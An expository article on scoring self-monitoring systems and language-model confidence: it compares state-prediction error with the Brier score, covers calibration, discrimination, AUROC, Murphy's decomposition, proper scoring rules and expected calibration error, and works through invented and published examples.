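# Squared error, calibration and error detection in self-monitoring systems

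## What a self-monitoring system predicts and three ways to score it

A self-monitoring system performs a task and also predicts something about itself. The task, such as answering a question, choosing a move or simulating a fluid, is called the *first-order task*. The part or output of the system that makes the prediction is the *monitor*. Psychologists study the same arrangement in people and call it metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the idea is used for large language models, divides it into monitoring, such as judging how uncertain an answer is, and control, such as changing strategy because of that judgment. A system's skill at monitoring can differ from its skill at the task, just as a weak chess player may be an excellent judge of which of her moves were mistakes.

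Engineers often train and judge monitors by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between each predicted value and the value that followed. Whether a low error means that the system detects its own mistakes well depends first on what the monitor predicts, which differs considerably between monitors.

### An agent, a simulator and a language model

Some monitors predict the system's own internal state. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, built a small agent for a simulated one-dimensional world with five food sources and two predators. Its first-order task is to move left, stay put or move right so that it eats and avoids capture. Three recurrent cells running at different speeds hold the agent's internal state as 96 numbers. A module called the temporal self-model compresses this state to 16 numbers and uses them to predict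 the full state five steps later. The mean squared difference between the predicted and actual states becomes one term of the training loss. This term doesn't measure whether the agent's moves were good. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) applies a similar loss to agents that act on images, as an aid to learning rather than a form of self-assessment.

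Other monitors predict the size of the system's next error. Scheinker (2026), in *Round-Trip Consistency*, trained a neural network to simulate, among other things, magnetohydrodynamics, the flow of electrically conducting fluids. The simulator feeds its own predictions back in as inputs, so small errors compound, and in real use the true state isn't available for comparison. The network can step either forward or backward in time, so the monitor runs the simulation forward some number of steps, runs it back the same number, and measures how far the result is from the starting point. An error-free model would return exactly to the start, so the monitor uses this discrepancy as a proxy for the unobservable error. A formula fitted on training runs then converts the discrepancy into a predicted error size with a range around it. The forward and backward errors could in principle cancel, so Scheinker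 treats a small discrepancy as evidence of accuracy, not proof.

A language model can state its confidence directly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and to assign each a probability of success. The model then worked on the problems for about three weeks. The researchers excluded eight conjectures that already had solutions and five with faulty formulations. The model had solved nine of the remaining 87.

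A *confidence* is the probability the monitor assigns to an output being correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual way to test it. The model receives a question and produces a reasoning trace, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. An automatic checker then marks the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence can also come from a separate program. In *PredictaBoard* (2025), a program called the assessor predicts whether a language model will succeed on each item, and the scoring works the same way.

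### Two squared errors that look alike

These cases give rise to two quantities that both go by the name of mean squared error. *State-prediction error* is the mean squared difference between a quantity the system predicts about itself and the value that follows. If the system predicts ŝ and the value turns out to be s, then over n predictions

state-prediction error = (1/n) Σ (ŝ − s)².

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. With confidence p, and with y equal to 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one,

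Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)².

Lower is better for both state-prediction error and the Brier score, and the two are calculated the same way. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that this similarity causes confusion. Mean squared error usually compares one real quantity with another, while the Brier score compares a probability with an event that either happened or did not. A state-prediction error of zero would mean that the monitor predicted every number exactly. A Brier score of zero requires every forecast to be 0 or 1 and correct, which Hoessly considers more likely to indicate overfitting or a mistake than a perfect model.

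State-prediction error does not involve confidence, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to mistakes. In Xie's agent, the slow cells were more predictable than the fast ones because they change less from one step to the next. Training can also make the target easier to predict. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained image and text classifiers to also predict some of their own internal activations, scored by squared error. Because the predictions and the activations both depend on the network's weights, training can reduce the error either by improving the predictions or by making the activations simpler to predict. The researchers found that the networks did become simpler on two measures of complexity, and in most comparisons the effect grew as the extra task carried more weight. In the handwritten-digit experiments,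 accuracy on the original task did not improve.

Xie's agent also has a confidence output, a single number between 0 and 1 that comes from a different module. The self-prediction error fell over training, but the confidence hardly changed. In the run that Xie examined most closely, it averaged 0.47 over 10,000 steps with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the standard deviation did not exceed 0.0051 in any of the 20 runs. This is unsurprising because no term of the training loss compared the confidence with any outcome. The falling self-prediction error was therefore not evidence that the agent was learning which of its moves were good or bad.

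Squared errors appear at two levels in the simulator example. Scheinker's monitor tries to predict the mean squared error of the simulator's predictions about the fluid, which is an error on the first-order task. The monitor's own error is the gap between the predicted and actual size of that error. On a logarithmic scale, the root mean squared gap was 0.13, compared with 0.34 for a baseline that used only how many steps ahead the simulation had run. This is again state-prediction error, applied to an unusually useful quantity. It is still not a Brier score, because it doesn't involve a probability of being right.

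### Calibration, discrimination and the worth of a flag

Judging a monitor is easier if you know the *base rate*, the share of outputs that are right before anyone consults it. For the conjectures it was 9 in 87, or about 10%. Brier scores depend heavily on the base rate and on how predictable the individual cases are, regardless of the forecaster's skill. Hoessly simulated two medical forecasts. One predicted osteoporosis, which 7% of people in the underlying survey had, and overstated every probability by 0.1. The other predicted smoking, which had a prevalence of 26.3%, and gave the true probabilities. The biased forecast had a median score of 0.064 and the perfect one 0.168. Lower scores are better, so comparing them would wrongly favor the biased forecast.

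*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of correct outputs. When a calibrated monitor gives outputs a confidence of 0.8, 80% of them are correct. Calibration is a property of groups of outputs, so a single answer can't show whether a monitor is calibrated.

*Discrimination* is the degree to which confidence is higher on right outputs than on wrong ones. Halving every confidence leaves discrimination unchanged but almost certainly changes calibration. Neither property guarantees the other. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the standard example of a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the wrong answers. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning,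 reports a ranking measure, AUROC, alongside calibration error and Brier score. It calls discrimination "failure prediction". AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn right output has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, so random confidence would score about 0.5.

The conjecture study shows the opposite combination in a real system. The model's mean probability of success was 0.617 and its actual success rate was 0.103, so its probabilities were far too high. Yet its AUROC was 0.714. It solved two of the 42 problems to which it gave between 0.50 and 0.59, and three of the eight to which it gave between 0.80 and 0.89. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with those the model rated highest. The AUROC calls for some caution because it rests on nine successes, some of which came from linked problems with the same proof strategy. The model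 also chose problems it rated at 50% or more, so the study doesn't show how well its lower ratings would have predicted success.

Even specialists confuse these properties. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models, ranked the models' calibration by Brier score and named Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated, at 0.103. But the paper's own breakdown shows that this model was underconfident on all four types of question. A guesser who picks one of four options at random and always gives a confidence of 25% is perfectly calibrated over many questions, yet scores 0.1875, far worse than the winner. The ranking is sensible, since the model's confidence carries information that the guesser's lacks, but it isn't a ranking of calibration.

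*Error-detection utility* is the loss avoided by acting on the monitor's flags, compared with the best policy that ignores them. Acting on a flag might mean sending an answer to a human checker, calling a slower and more reliable program, or giving no answer. The utility therefore depends on the losses assigned to errors and checks as well as on the monitor. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding enough doubtful answers to bring the error rate down to 5% also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones. That trade-off might be acceptable in a hospital but probably not in a search engine.

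Scheinker reports the properties separately, and a single number would not have captured them all. On 50 simulated flows kept out of training, the monitor's two ranges, built to contain the true error 68.3% and 95.4% of the time, did so 66.3% and 95.1% of the time. When the prediction is a quantity instead of a yes-or-no outcome, calibration means that the ranges contain the true value as often as they should, and these ranges come close. Setting aside the 20% of predictions with the highest predicted error reduced the average error of the rest by 15%, while setting aside the predictions furthest ahead in time reduced it by only 5%.

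Scheinker also tried a more familiar kind of monitor, which runs the simulation five times with different random noise and treats disagreement between the runs as a sign of error. On flows like those in training, it predicted the size of the error slightly better than the round-trip monitor did. It did worse on the Orszag–Tang vortex, a standard test flow that was not in the training data. After five steps, the five runs agreed more closely on the vortex than on any of the 50 familiar flows, so the five-run monitor ranked the vortex as the safest case, while the round-trip monitor ranked it as the most dangerous. The five-run monitor therefore missed the case that most needed a warning, despite its better estimates of error size on familiar flows, though a single vortex cannot show how often this happens.

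Plans for other kinds of monitors use the same division. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a network that predicts how altering one of its parts would affect its function. The test uses alterations made only after training ends and scores the predictions on error, ranking and calibration measures fixed in advance.

### Monitors A, B and C

An invented example shows exactly how these scores differ. A system gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, and three monitors each assign a confidence to every answer.

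| Monitor | Confidence given | Share of those answers that are right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on all 1,000 | 90% | 0.090 |
| B | 1.00 on 900 | 100% | 0.098 |
| | 0.99 on 100 | 0% | |
| C | 0.6 on 200 | 60% | 0.0675 |
| | 0.975 on 800 | 97.5% | |

Monitor A's squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 on each of the 900 right answers and 0.9² = 0.81 on each of the 100 wrong ones, for a total of 90, or 0.090 per answer. Monitor B's is zero on each right answer and 0.99² = 0.9801 on each wrong one, for a total of 98.01. Monitor C's adds up to 48 on the 200 answers in its lower group, 80 of which are wrong, and 19.5 on the 800 in its upper group, 20 of which are wrong, for a total of 67.5.

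Monitor A is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish errors from correct answers, so using it to find the 100 errors is no better than picking answers at random. Monitor B distinguishes them perfectly, since the answers it marks 0.99 are exactly the 100 errors. But its calibration on those answers is extremely poor, and a user who read 0.99 as a 99% chance of being correct would accept every error. B is therefore useful only to someone who has already learned from checked answers which scores indicate errors. Monitor C is calibrated and distinguishes errors imperfectly. Checking the 200 answers it marks as doubtful would catch 80 of the 100 errors.

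C has the best Brier score, followed by A and then B, so the monitor that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones scores better than the monitor that separates them perfectly.

Monitor B is contrived, but some real systems resemble A. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. They lack A's calibration, though the difference would be small on tasks where they are nearly always right. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that the Brier score can favour naive systems like these when one outcome is much more common than the other, as right answers are here.

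The conjecture study shows a milder form of the contrast between A and B. Khaitan and colleagues' model had a Brier score of 0.351 on the 87 problems, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 0.5 every time. A constant forecast of 0.103, the actual success rate, would have scored 0.093. But nobody could have known that rate in advance, and a constant forecast would not have helped a mathematician choose which problem to try first.

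## What squared error implies when it is taken apart

Monitor A has a better Brier score than monitor B, even though A detects none of the errors and B detects all of them. This is because the score combines calibration with how well the confidence values separate right outputs from wrong ones. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the score into three terms that measure these two properties separately. He worked on weather forecasts, but the algebra holds for any probability of a yes-or-no event.

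### Murphy's three terms

Suppose a monitor uses only a few distinct confidence values, as A, B and C do. We can then group its outputs by confidence, with one group for each value. For group k, let pₖ be the confidence, rₖ the share of its outputs that are right, and wₖ the group's share of all outputs. Let b be the base rate, here the share of all outputs that are right.

Take one output from group k, with y equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The difference between confidence and outcome has two parts:

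pₖ − y = (pₖ − rₖ) + (rₖ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(pₖ − y)² = (pₖ − rₖ)² + 2(pₖ − rₖ)(rₖ − y) + (rₖ − y)².

Now average over the group. The first term is the same for every output. The middle term averages to zero, because the average of y within the group is rₖ. In the last term, a share rₖ of the outputs contributes (1 − rₖ)² each and a share 1 − rₖ contributes rₖ² each, which comes to rₖ(1 − rₖ). Weighting the groups by size then gives

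Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − rₖ)² + Σ wₖrₖ(1 − rₖ).

The second sum is the average variance of the outcomes inside the groups. The variance of all the outcomes together is b(1 − b), and it equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between them, Σ wₖ(rₖ − b)². Substituting this into the formula produces Murphy's three terms:

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − rₖ)² − Σ wₖ(rₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

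= reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*Reliability*, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so its best value is zero. *Resolution* measures how far success rates differ between levels of confidence, and higher is better. *Uncertainty* depends only on the base rate, so the monitor can't affect it.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert reaches the same result by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts: the monitor's forecasts, a corrected set that replaces each confidence with its group's success rate, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Reliability is how much the correction would improve the monitor's score. Resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the constant one, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

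In the example, 90% of the answers are right, so uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for all three monitors.

| Monitor | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.098 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.098 |
| C | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |

B's resolution is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, the highest possible value at this base rate. But B's confidence is 0.99 too high on the 10% of answers that are wrong, so its reliability term is 0.1 × 0.99² = 0.098, which more than cancels the gain from resolution. C's resolution is 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.0225, and its reliability term is zero.

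Siegert sorted 27 years of forecasts of whether the coming European summer would be warmer than the last into five bands of probability. Their Brier score was 0.139, with a reliability of 0.022, a resolution of 0.125, which is subtracted, and an uncertainty of 0.241. The forecasts were a good guide to which summers would be warmer, and miscalibration accounted for only a small part of the score.

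### Calibration plus refinement

The two-sum formula one step before the end of the derivation is itself a decomposition. The first sum is the calibration term, which is identical to reliability. The second is *refinement*, which equals uncertainty minus resolution, so lower is better. Older papers can be confusing because the terminology changed. *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) reports that Murphy called refinement "resolution" when he published the two-part version in 1972, then used the same word for a different quantity a year later.

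DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, prove that all proper scoring rules split into calibration and refinement in this way. Their counterpart to monitor A is a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. They call this forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that frequency. Given two calibrated forecasters, they call the first at least as refined as the second if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts could reproduce the second one's. Roughly, the more refined forecaster gives probabilities closer to 0 and 1 while remaining calibrated. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends the three-term version to proper scores for events with any finite number of outcomes.

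Refinement is the lowest score that anyone could reach by keeping the monitor's groups and changing only the number attached to each. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves this for every proper score. Changing the numbers can therefore remove the calibration term of the Brier score but not the refinement term. B's refinement is zero, so replacing its 0.99 with 0 would make it a perfect monitor. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a way to make such corrections while the forecasts are still coming in. The simplest version replaces each forecast with the average outcome so far on the occasions when the forecaster gave that same value.

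A better monitor might still reduce refinement loss, which Kull and Flach divide into two parts. They illustrate this with an invented task that has eight cases and two features. Both of their models use only the first feature and sort the cases into the same two groups, so both have a refinement loss of 0.219. (Kull and Flach's version of the Brier score is twice the usual one, so the figures here are half of theirs.) The models' total scores, 0.250 and 0.235, differ only because one is better calibrated. Of the 0.219, 0.031 is *grouping loss*, which arises because the models give the same probability to cases they could have distinguished using the second feature. The other 0.188 is *irreducible loss*, which even an ideal model with both features would incur.

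In a self-monitoring system, grouping loss indicates that the monitor isn't using information it already has, while irreducible loss can be lowered only with new information, such as a second attempt at the question. Monitor A's 0.09 could be grouping loss, irreducible loss or a mixture. Separating them requires an estimate of each answer's true chance of being right, which the confidences and outcomes alone don't provide.

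### Changing the numbers without changing the order

Applying a strictly increasing function to confidence values preserves their order and any ties. AUROC depends only on how right outputs rank against wrong ones, so it stays the same. The groups of outputs with equal confidence also keep the same members and success rates, so resolution doesn't change either. Any change in the Brier score must therefore come from reliability.

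Monitor C shows how large that change can be. When one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has higher confidence 69.3% of the time and the two tie 28% of the time. Counting ties as half, C's AUROC is 0.693 + 0.14 = 0.833. Halving C's confidences turns 0.6 into 0.3 and 0.975 into 0.4875. The AUROC stays at 0.833 and the resolution at 0.0225, but reliability rises from 0 to 0.208 and the Brier score from 0.0675 to 0.276. The halved version is as good at finding errors as the original, yet its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get.

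The word "strictly" matters because rounding C's confidences to the nearest whole number gives 1 for every answer, which merges the two groups and loses the information that distinguished them. The direction also matters, but only for AUROC. If C swapped its two values, giving 0.975 to the doubtful answers and 0.6 to the safe ones, its resolution would still be 0.0225 but its AUROC would fall to 0.167. Resolution measures whether the groups' success rates differ, regardless of which group has the higher confidence.

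Perfectly calibrated monitors can also rank differently on Brier score and AUROC. Suppose monitor D gives a confidence of 0 to 28 of the 100 wrong answers and 0.926 to the remaining 972 answers, of which 900 are right. D is calibrated, to within rounding, and its Brier score of 0.0667 is slightly better than C's 0.0675, but its AUROC is lower, at 0.64. D identifies 28 errors but doesn't separate the other 72 from the right answers, while C provides weaker evidence about many more errors. D still has the better Brier score because squaring gives a lot of weight to the few errors it gets exactly right.

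### When errors are rare

Suppose now that only 1% of a system's answers are wrong and that its monitor always gives a confidence of 0.99. The squared error is 0.0001 on each right answer and 0.9801 on each wrong one, so the Brier score is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099.

This score looks much better than C's 0.0675, even though the monitor never distinguishes one answer from another and finds no errors. The score is low because uncertainty at this base rate is only 0.0099. That is also the most that any monitor could gain by separating right answers from wrong ones.

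A much more useful monitor would lower the score only slightly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a calibrated monitor marks 50 answers as doubtful, including 8 of the 10 errors. It gives those 50 answers a confidence of 0.84 and the other 950 a confidence of 0.998. Checking just the doubtful 5% of answers would catch 80% of the errors, but the Brier score falls only from 0.0099 to 0.0087.

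A small miscalibration is enough to cancel the useful monitor's advantage. If every confidence were 0.035 lower, the reliability term would rise by 0.035², or about 0.0012, and this monitor would score slightly worse than the constant one. Anyone comparing monitors for a highly accurate system by Brier score alone could therefore easily choose the one that detects no errors. Forecasters often divide the improvement by the constant forecast's score. By this measure, the calibrated version of the useful monitor removes about 12% of the constant forecast's loss. This makes small gains easier to see, but it doesn't separate resolution from reliability.

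### Squared error for a predicted quantity

State-prediction error has a similar structure. Let s be the value that follows, such as the agent's next internal state, and let ŝ be the prediction. Given everything the monitor knows when it predicts, the expected squared error is

E[(ŝ − s)²] = Var(s) + (ŝ − E[s])².

Webster derives this for a yes-or-no outcome in *Decomposing the Brier score as simple expectations* by adding and subtracting the mean inside the square, and the same steps work for any quantity with a finite variance. The monitor controls only the last term, which is smallest when ŝ is the mean of s given the available information. Training on squared error therefore pushes ŝ toward this *conditional mean*.

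For a yes-or-no outcome, the conditional mean is the probability of a yes. It determines everything else about the outcome's distribution, including its variance, p(1 − p), so a calibrated confidence of 0.9 implies an expected squared error of 0.09. For a quantity that can take many values, the mean does not determine the spread. If the next value is certain to be 5, the best prediction is 5 and the expected squared error is 0. If the next value is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the best prediction is still 5, but the expected squared error is 25. A monitor that reports only its best prediction outputs 5 in both cases, so its output doesn't show which error to expect, even if nobody could improve on its predictions.

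A low error may also mean only that the target hardly varies. If a state has a standard deviation of 0.1, always predicting its average gives a mean squared error of 0.01. That error is worthless as evidence of skill here, though it would be impressive for a state that ranges widely. The raw figure therefore means little without the target's variance or the error of a simple alternative for comparison. This is one reason to be careful with agents such as Xie's, in which some internal cells change slowly by design.

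Systems with the same mean squared error can also fail in very different ways. Suppose one system's prediction is off by 0.2 at every step, while another's is exact on 99% of steps and off by 2 on the other 1%. Both have a mean squared error of 0.04, since 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. If the application can tolerate errors up to 1, the first system never fails and the second fails on 1% of steps. A monitor that reported an expected squared error of 0.04 at every step would be correct on average for both systems, but would not help anyone find the second system's bad steps.

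One remedy is to have the monitor predict a whole distribution and score that. Siegert discusses the *continuous ranked probability score*, which amounts to a Brier score for the statement "the value will be at most x", added up over every possible x. It penalises a distribution for being too wide or too narrow, as well as for being centred in the wrong place.

Siegert applies the decomposition to forecasts of average European summer temperature, each made up of 24 simulations. The forecasts scored 0.138 kelvin, compared with 0.22 for a reference forecast that used only the historical range of temperatures. But summers had been getting warmer, and a reference forecast that also used the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18. Using this better reference reduced the resolution from 0.079 to 0.043, so nearly half of the forecasts' apparent skill reflected information already available from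 the previous summer. Similarly, if a system makes most of its mistakes on long problems, its self-monitor should have to beat a forecast based on length.

### What a low score does establish

A low squared error still limits how miscalibrated a monitor can be. Refinement is an average of variances and can't be negative, so the calibration term can't exceed the Brier score. If a monitor has a Brier score of 0.01, its calibration term is at most 0.01, and the root-mean-square gap between its confidence and the success rate at that confidence, taken over all outputs, is at most 0.1.

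This limit applies to the average over all outputs and can be very loose for a small group. If 1% of answers were wrong, a monitor could give 1.00 to every right answer and 0.99 to every wrong one, like B, and have a Brier score of only 0.0098, even though its confidence in the wrong answers would be too high by 0.99. The rarer the errors, the more overconfident a monitor can be about them and still have a low score.

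Comparing a monitor with a constant forecast of the base rate gives a second guarantee. The constant forecast's score equals the uncertainty term, so a monitor that beats it must have a larger resolution term than reliability term. Its resolution is at least the difference between the two scores. C beats the constant forecast by 0.0225, so its resolution is at least 0.0225, and in this case it is exactly 0.0225.

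Webster also expands the score in a way that yields a stronger conclusion. Write p̄ for the average confidence, m₁ for the average on right outputs and m₀ for the average on wrong ones. Then

Brier score = b(1 − b) + (p̄ − b)² + Var(p) − 2b(1 − b)(m₁ − m₀).

The second and third terms can't be negative, so the score can fall below b(1 − b) only if m₁ is greater than m₀. A monitor that beats the constant must therefore assign higher average confidence to right outputs than to wrong ones. For C, the averages are 0.925 and 0.675.

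A monitor can beat the constant's Brier score and still have a poor AUROC. Suppose a monitor gives 0.9 to all 900 right answers, 0 to ten of the wrong ones and 0.901 to the other 90. Its Brier score is 0.082, better than the constant's 0.09, but its AUROC is 0.1, because in nine out of ten pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one has slightly higher confidence. Such cases are contrived, and a monitor that clearly beats the constant will usually have an AUROC above 0.5. Failing to beat the constant doesn't show that a monitor has a poor AUROC either, since B fails to beat it but separates right and wrong answers perfectly.

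### Five misreadings of the Brier score

Hoessly collects five common misconceptions about the Brier score in clinical research, all of which also apply to self-monitors. He simulated outcomes from known probabilities, so he could score perfect forecasts, which give each case its exact probability. This can't be done with real patients or a language model's answers, because nobody knows a patient's true risk or the true chance that an answer is right.

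Even a perfect model, whose forecasts match the true risks, can score well above zero. In these simulations, perfect forecasts had a median score of about 0.167 when the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A lower score on a different dataset also doesn't necessarily mean a better model, even when the base rates match. Forecasts with random errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179 on the evenly spread risks, while perfect forecasts scored 0.200 on risks that clustered closer to 50%, although the event occurred in half of the cases, on average, in both datasets. Comparing the scores of two self-monitors tested on different questions can mislead in the same way, even if both systems get the same share of answers right.

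The pattern follows from Hoessly's arithmetic. A forecast that is off by ε adds ε² to the expected score, whatever the true probability, so an error of 0.1 adds 0.01. If the true risk rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the forecast matches it exactly, the expected score still worsens by 0.07, seven times as much.

A lower Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibration, though introductory accounts still sometimes say it does. This is the third misconception on Hoessly's list. Hoessly simulated one forecaster who raised every probability by 0.1 and another who added or subtracted 0.1 at random. With evenly spread risks, both had a median Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.166 for perfect forecasts, but the first forecaster's average was 0.095 too high while the second's was correct.

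Raising every probability by 0.1 keeps the cases in order but makes the numbers wrong, so nearly all of the loss falls under Murphy's reliability term. Random errors in both directions leave the forecasts approximately calibrated, except near 0 and 1, but mix together cases with different risks, so the loss falls under his resolution term. A user could correct the first forecaster by subtracting 0.1 from each forecast, but no such correction exists for the second.

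Contrary to the last two misconceptions, a model that scores about the same as a constant base-rate forecast can be useful, and a reasonable model can score worse than the constant. Perfect forecasts of osteoporosis beat the constant by a median of only 0.011, because most people in the data had similar, low risks. With 300 cases and true risks between 0 and 20%, perfect forecasts scored worse than the constant by chance in 6% of the simulations. A self-monitor that narrowly fails to beat the base rate on a few hundred questions may therefore still be good.

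### The case for a single score

Hoessly's conclusion is not that people should abandon the Brier score. On a single dataset he regards it as a reliable relative measure of overall performance, because it is *strictly proper*. If an output has a chance q of being right and the monitor reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The lowest value occurs only at p = q. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper.

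Plausible alternatives fail this test. One is the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which resembles the Brier score. When q = 0.9, the expected absolute difference is 0.9 − 0.8p, which is lowest at p = 1, so a monitor trained on it would learn to report a confidence of 1 for answers that are wrong one time in ten.

The measures of single properties have their own weaknesses as overall scores. AUROC depends only on how the probabilities are ranked, not on their values, as the halved version of C showed. Calibration is easy to achieve without any knowledge of the subject. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the outcomes. Foster and Hart therefore argue in *Calibeating* that a test of expertise should use the Brier score instead of the calibration score. A monitor can improve its expected Brier score only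 by giving probabilities closer to the true ones, not by becoming vaguer or exaggerating. This is a strong argument for using the score to train monitors, or to choose between two of them on the same outputs.

The Brier score is twice the average loss of users who accept or reject outputs by their confidence, if the users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A user with threshold t accepts an output when its confidence is at least t, loses t by accepting a wrong output, and loses 1 − t by rejecting a right one. These losses make t the best threshold for anyone who treats the confidence as the probability that the output is right. If a right output has confidence p, the users with t above p reject it, and the average loss over all users is (1 − p)²/2. If the output is wrong, the users with t up to p accept it, and the average loss is p²/2. Doubling these losses gives (1 − p)² and p²,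 the squared errors that the Brier score averages.

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two decisions. The link between scores and decisions explains B's poor score. Users with thresholds between 0.99 and 1 would reject the 100 errors and nothing else, but everyone with a lower threshold would accept all 100.

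The argument's weakness is that a real application seldom has users with every possible threshold. Hoessly gives an example, borrowed from earlier work, of an event with a 10% chance of happening. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1 and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125, so the forecast that rules the event out scores better. If the event is a dangerous mistake by an AI agent, most people would prefer the monitor that overstates the risk.

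Every decision problem generates its own proper scoring rule, and the calibration term under that rule is the loss a user suffers by taking the forecasts at face value instead of responding to the actual frequency behind each one. Foster and Hart show in *Proper Calibeating* that if the calibration term shrinks to zero under squared error, it does so under every bounded proper score. Users can therefore take a calibrated monitor's forecasts at face value whatever decision they face. Refinement comparisons, however, can depend on the score. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated sets of forecasts whose comparison changes when another proper score replaces squared error.

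Monitor D has a better Brier score than monitor C, 0.0667 to 0.0675, but C has the better logarithmic score, 0.228 to 0.257. Proper scores can rank them differently because neither is more refined than the other in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense. Someone with time to check only 28 answers should choose D, because all 28 would be errors, compared with about 11 of 28 from C's doubtful group. With time to check 200, they should choose C, which would help them find 80 errors, about twice as many as D.

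## How calibration is measured on its own

Murphy's reliability term measures calibration directly when a monitor uses only a few confidence values. But many monitors output values such as 0.8731 that never occur twice. Grouping answers by confidence then puts each answer in its own group, with a success rate of either 0 or 1, and even a perfectly calibrated monitor looks badly miscalibrated. Avoiding this requires pooling answers with similar confidence, and the result depends on the pooling method.

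### Bins and expected calibration error

The usual method groups answers into bins by confidence and finds the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. A *reliability diagram* plots the share of right answers against the average confidence, so the points for a calibrated monitor lie near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the idea to tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920.

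*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in such a diagram, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard formula, which in slightly different notation is

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) |aₘ − cₘ|.

Bin m contains nₘ of the N answers, aₘ is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and cₘ is their average confidence. Monitor C has an ECE of zero, and halving its confidences raises the ECE to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4875 = 0.45.

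ECE is always at least as large as the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. In the conjecture study that difference was 0.514, so no choice of bins could make the model look calibrated.

In less extreme cases, ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes bins of equal width, which each cover the same range of confidence, and bins of equal size, which each contain the same number of answers. With equal widths, nearly all of a very confident system's answers may fall in the top bin. With either kind, opposite errors inside a bin cancel. Suppose a monitor gives 0.92 to half its answers, of which 98% are right, and 0.98 to the other half, of which 92% are right. With ten bins of equal width, all the answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are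 both 95%, so ECE is zero. With twenty, the two halves fall in separate bins and ECE is 0.06.

This happens with real forecasts too. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, from one rainy season. The diagram changed drastically depending on whether they used 9, 10 or 11 bins. With so few forecasts, the average bin contained fewer than ten.

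### Why a perfect monitor has an ECE of 0.024

Small bins also make ECE too high on average for a calibrated monitor. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor gives confidences very close to 0.9 to 1,000 answers, and we sort them into ten bins of 100. We expect 90 right answers per bin, but by chance one bin might have 87 and another 92. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these deviations don't cancel.

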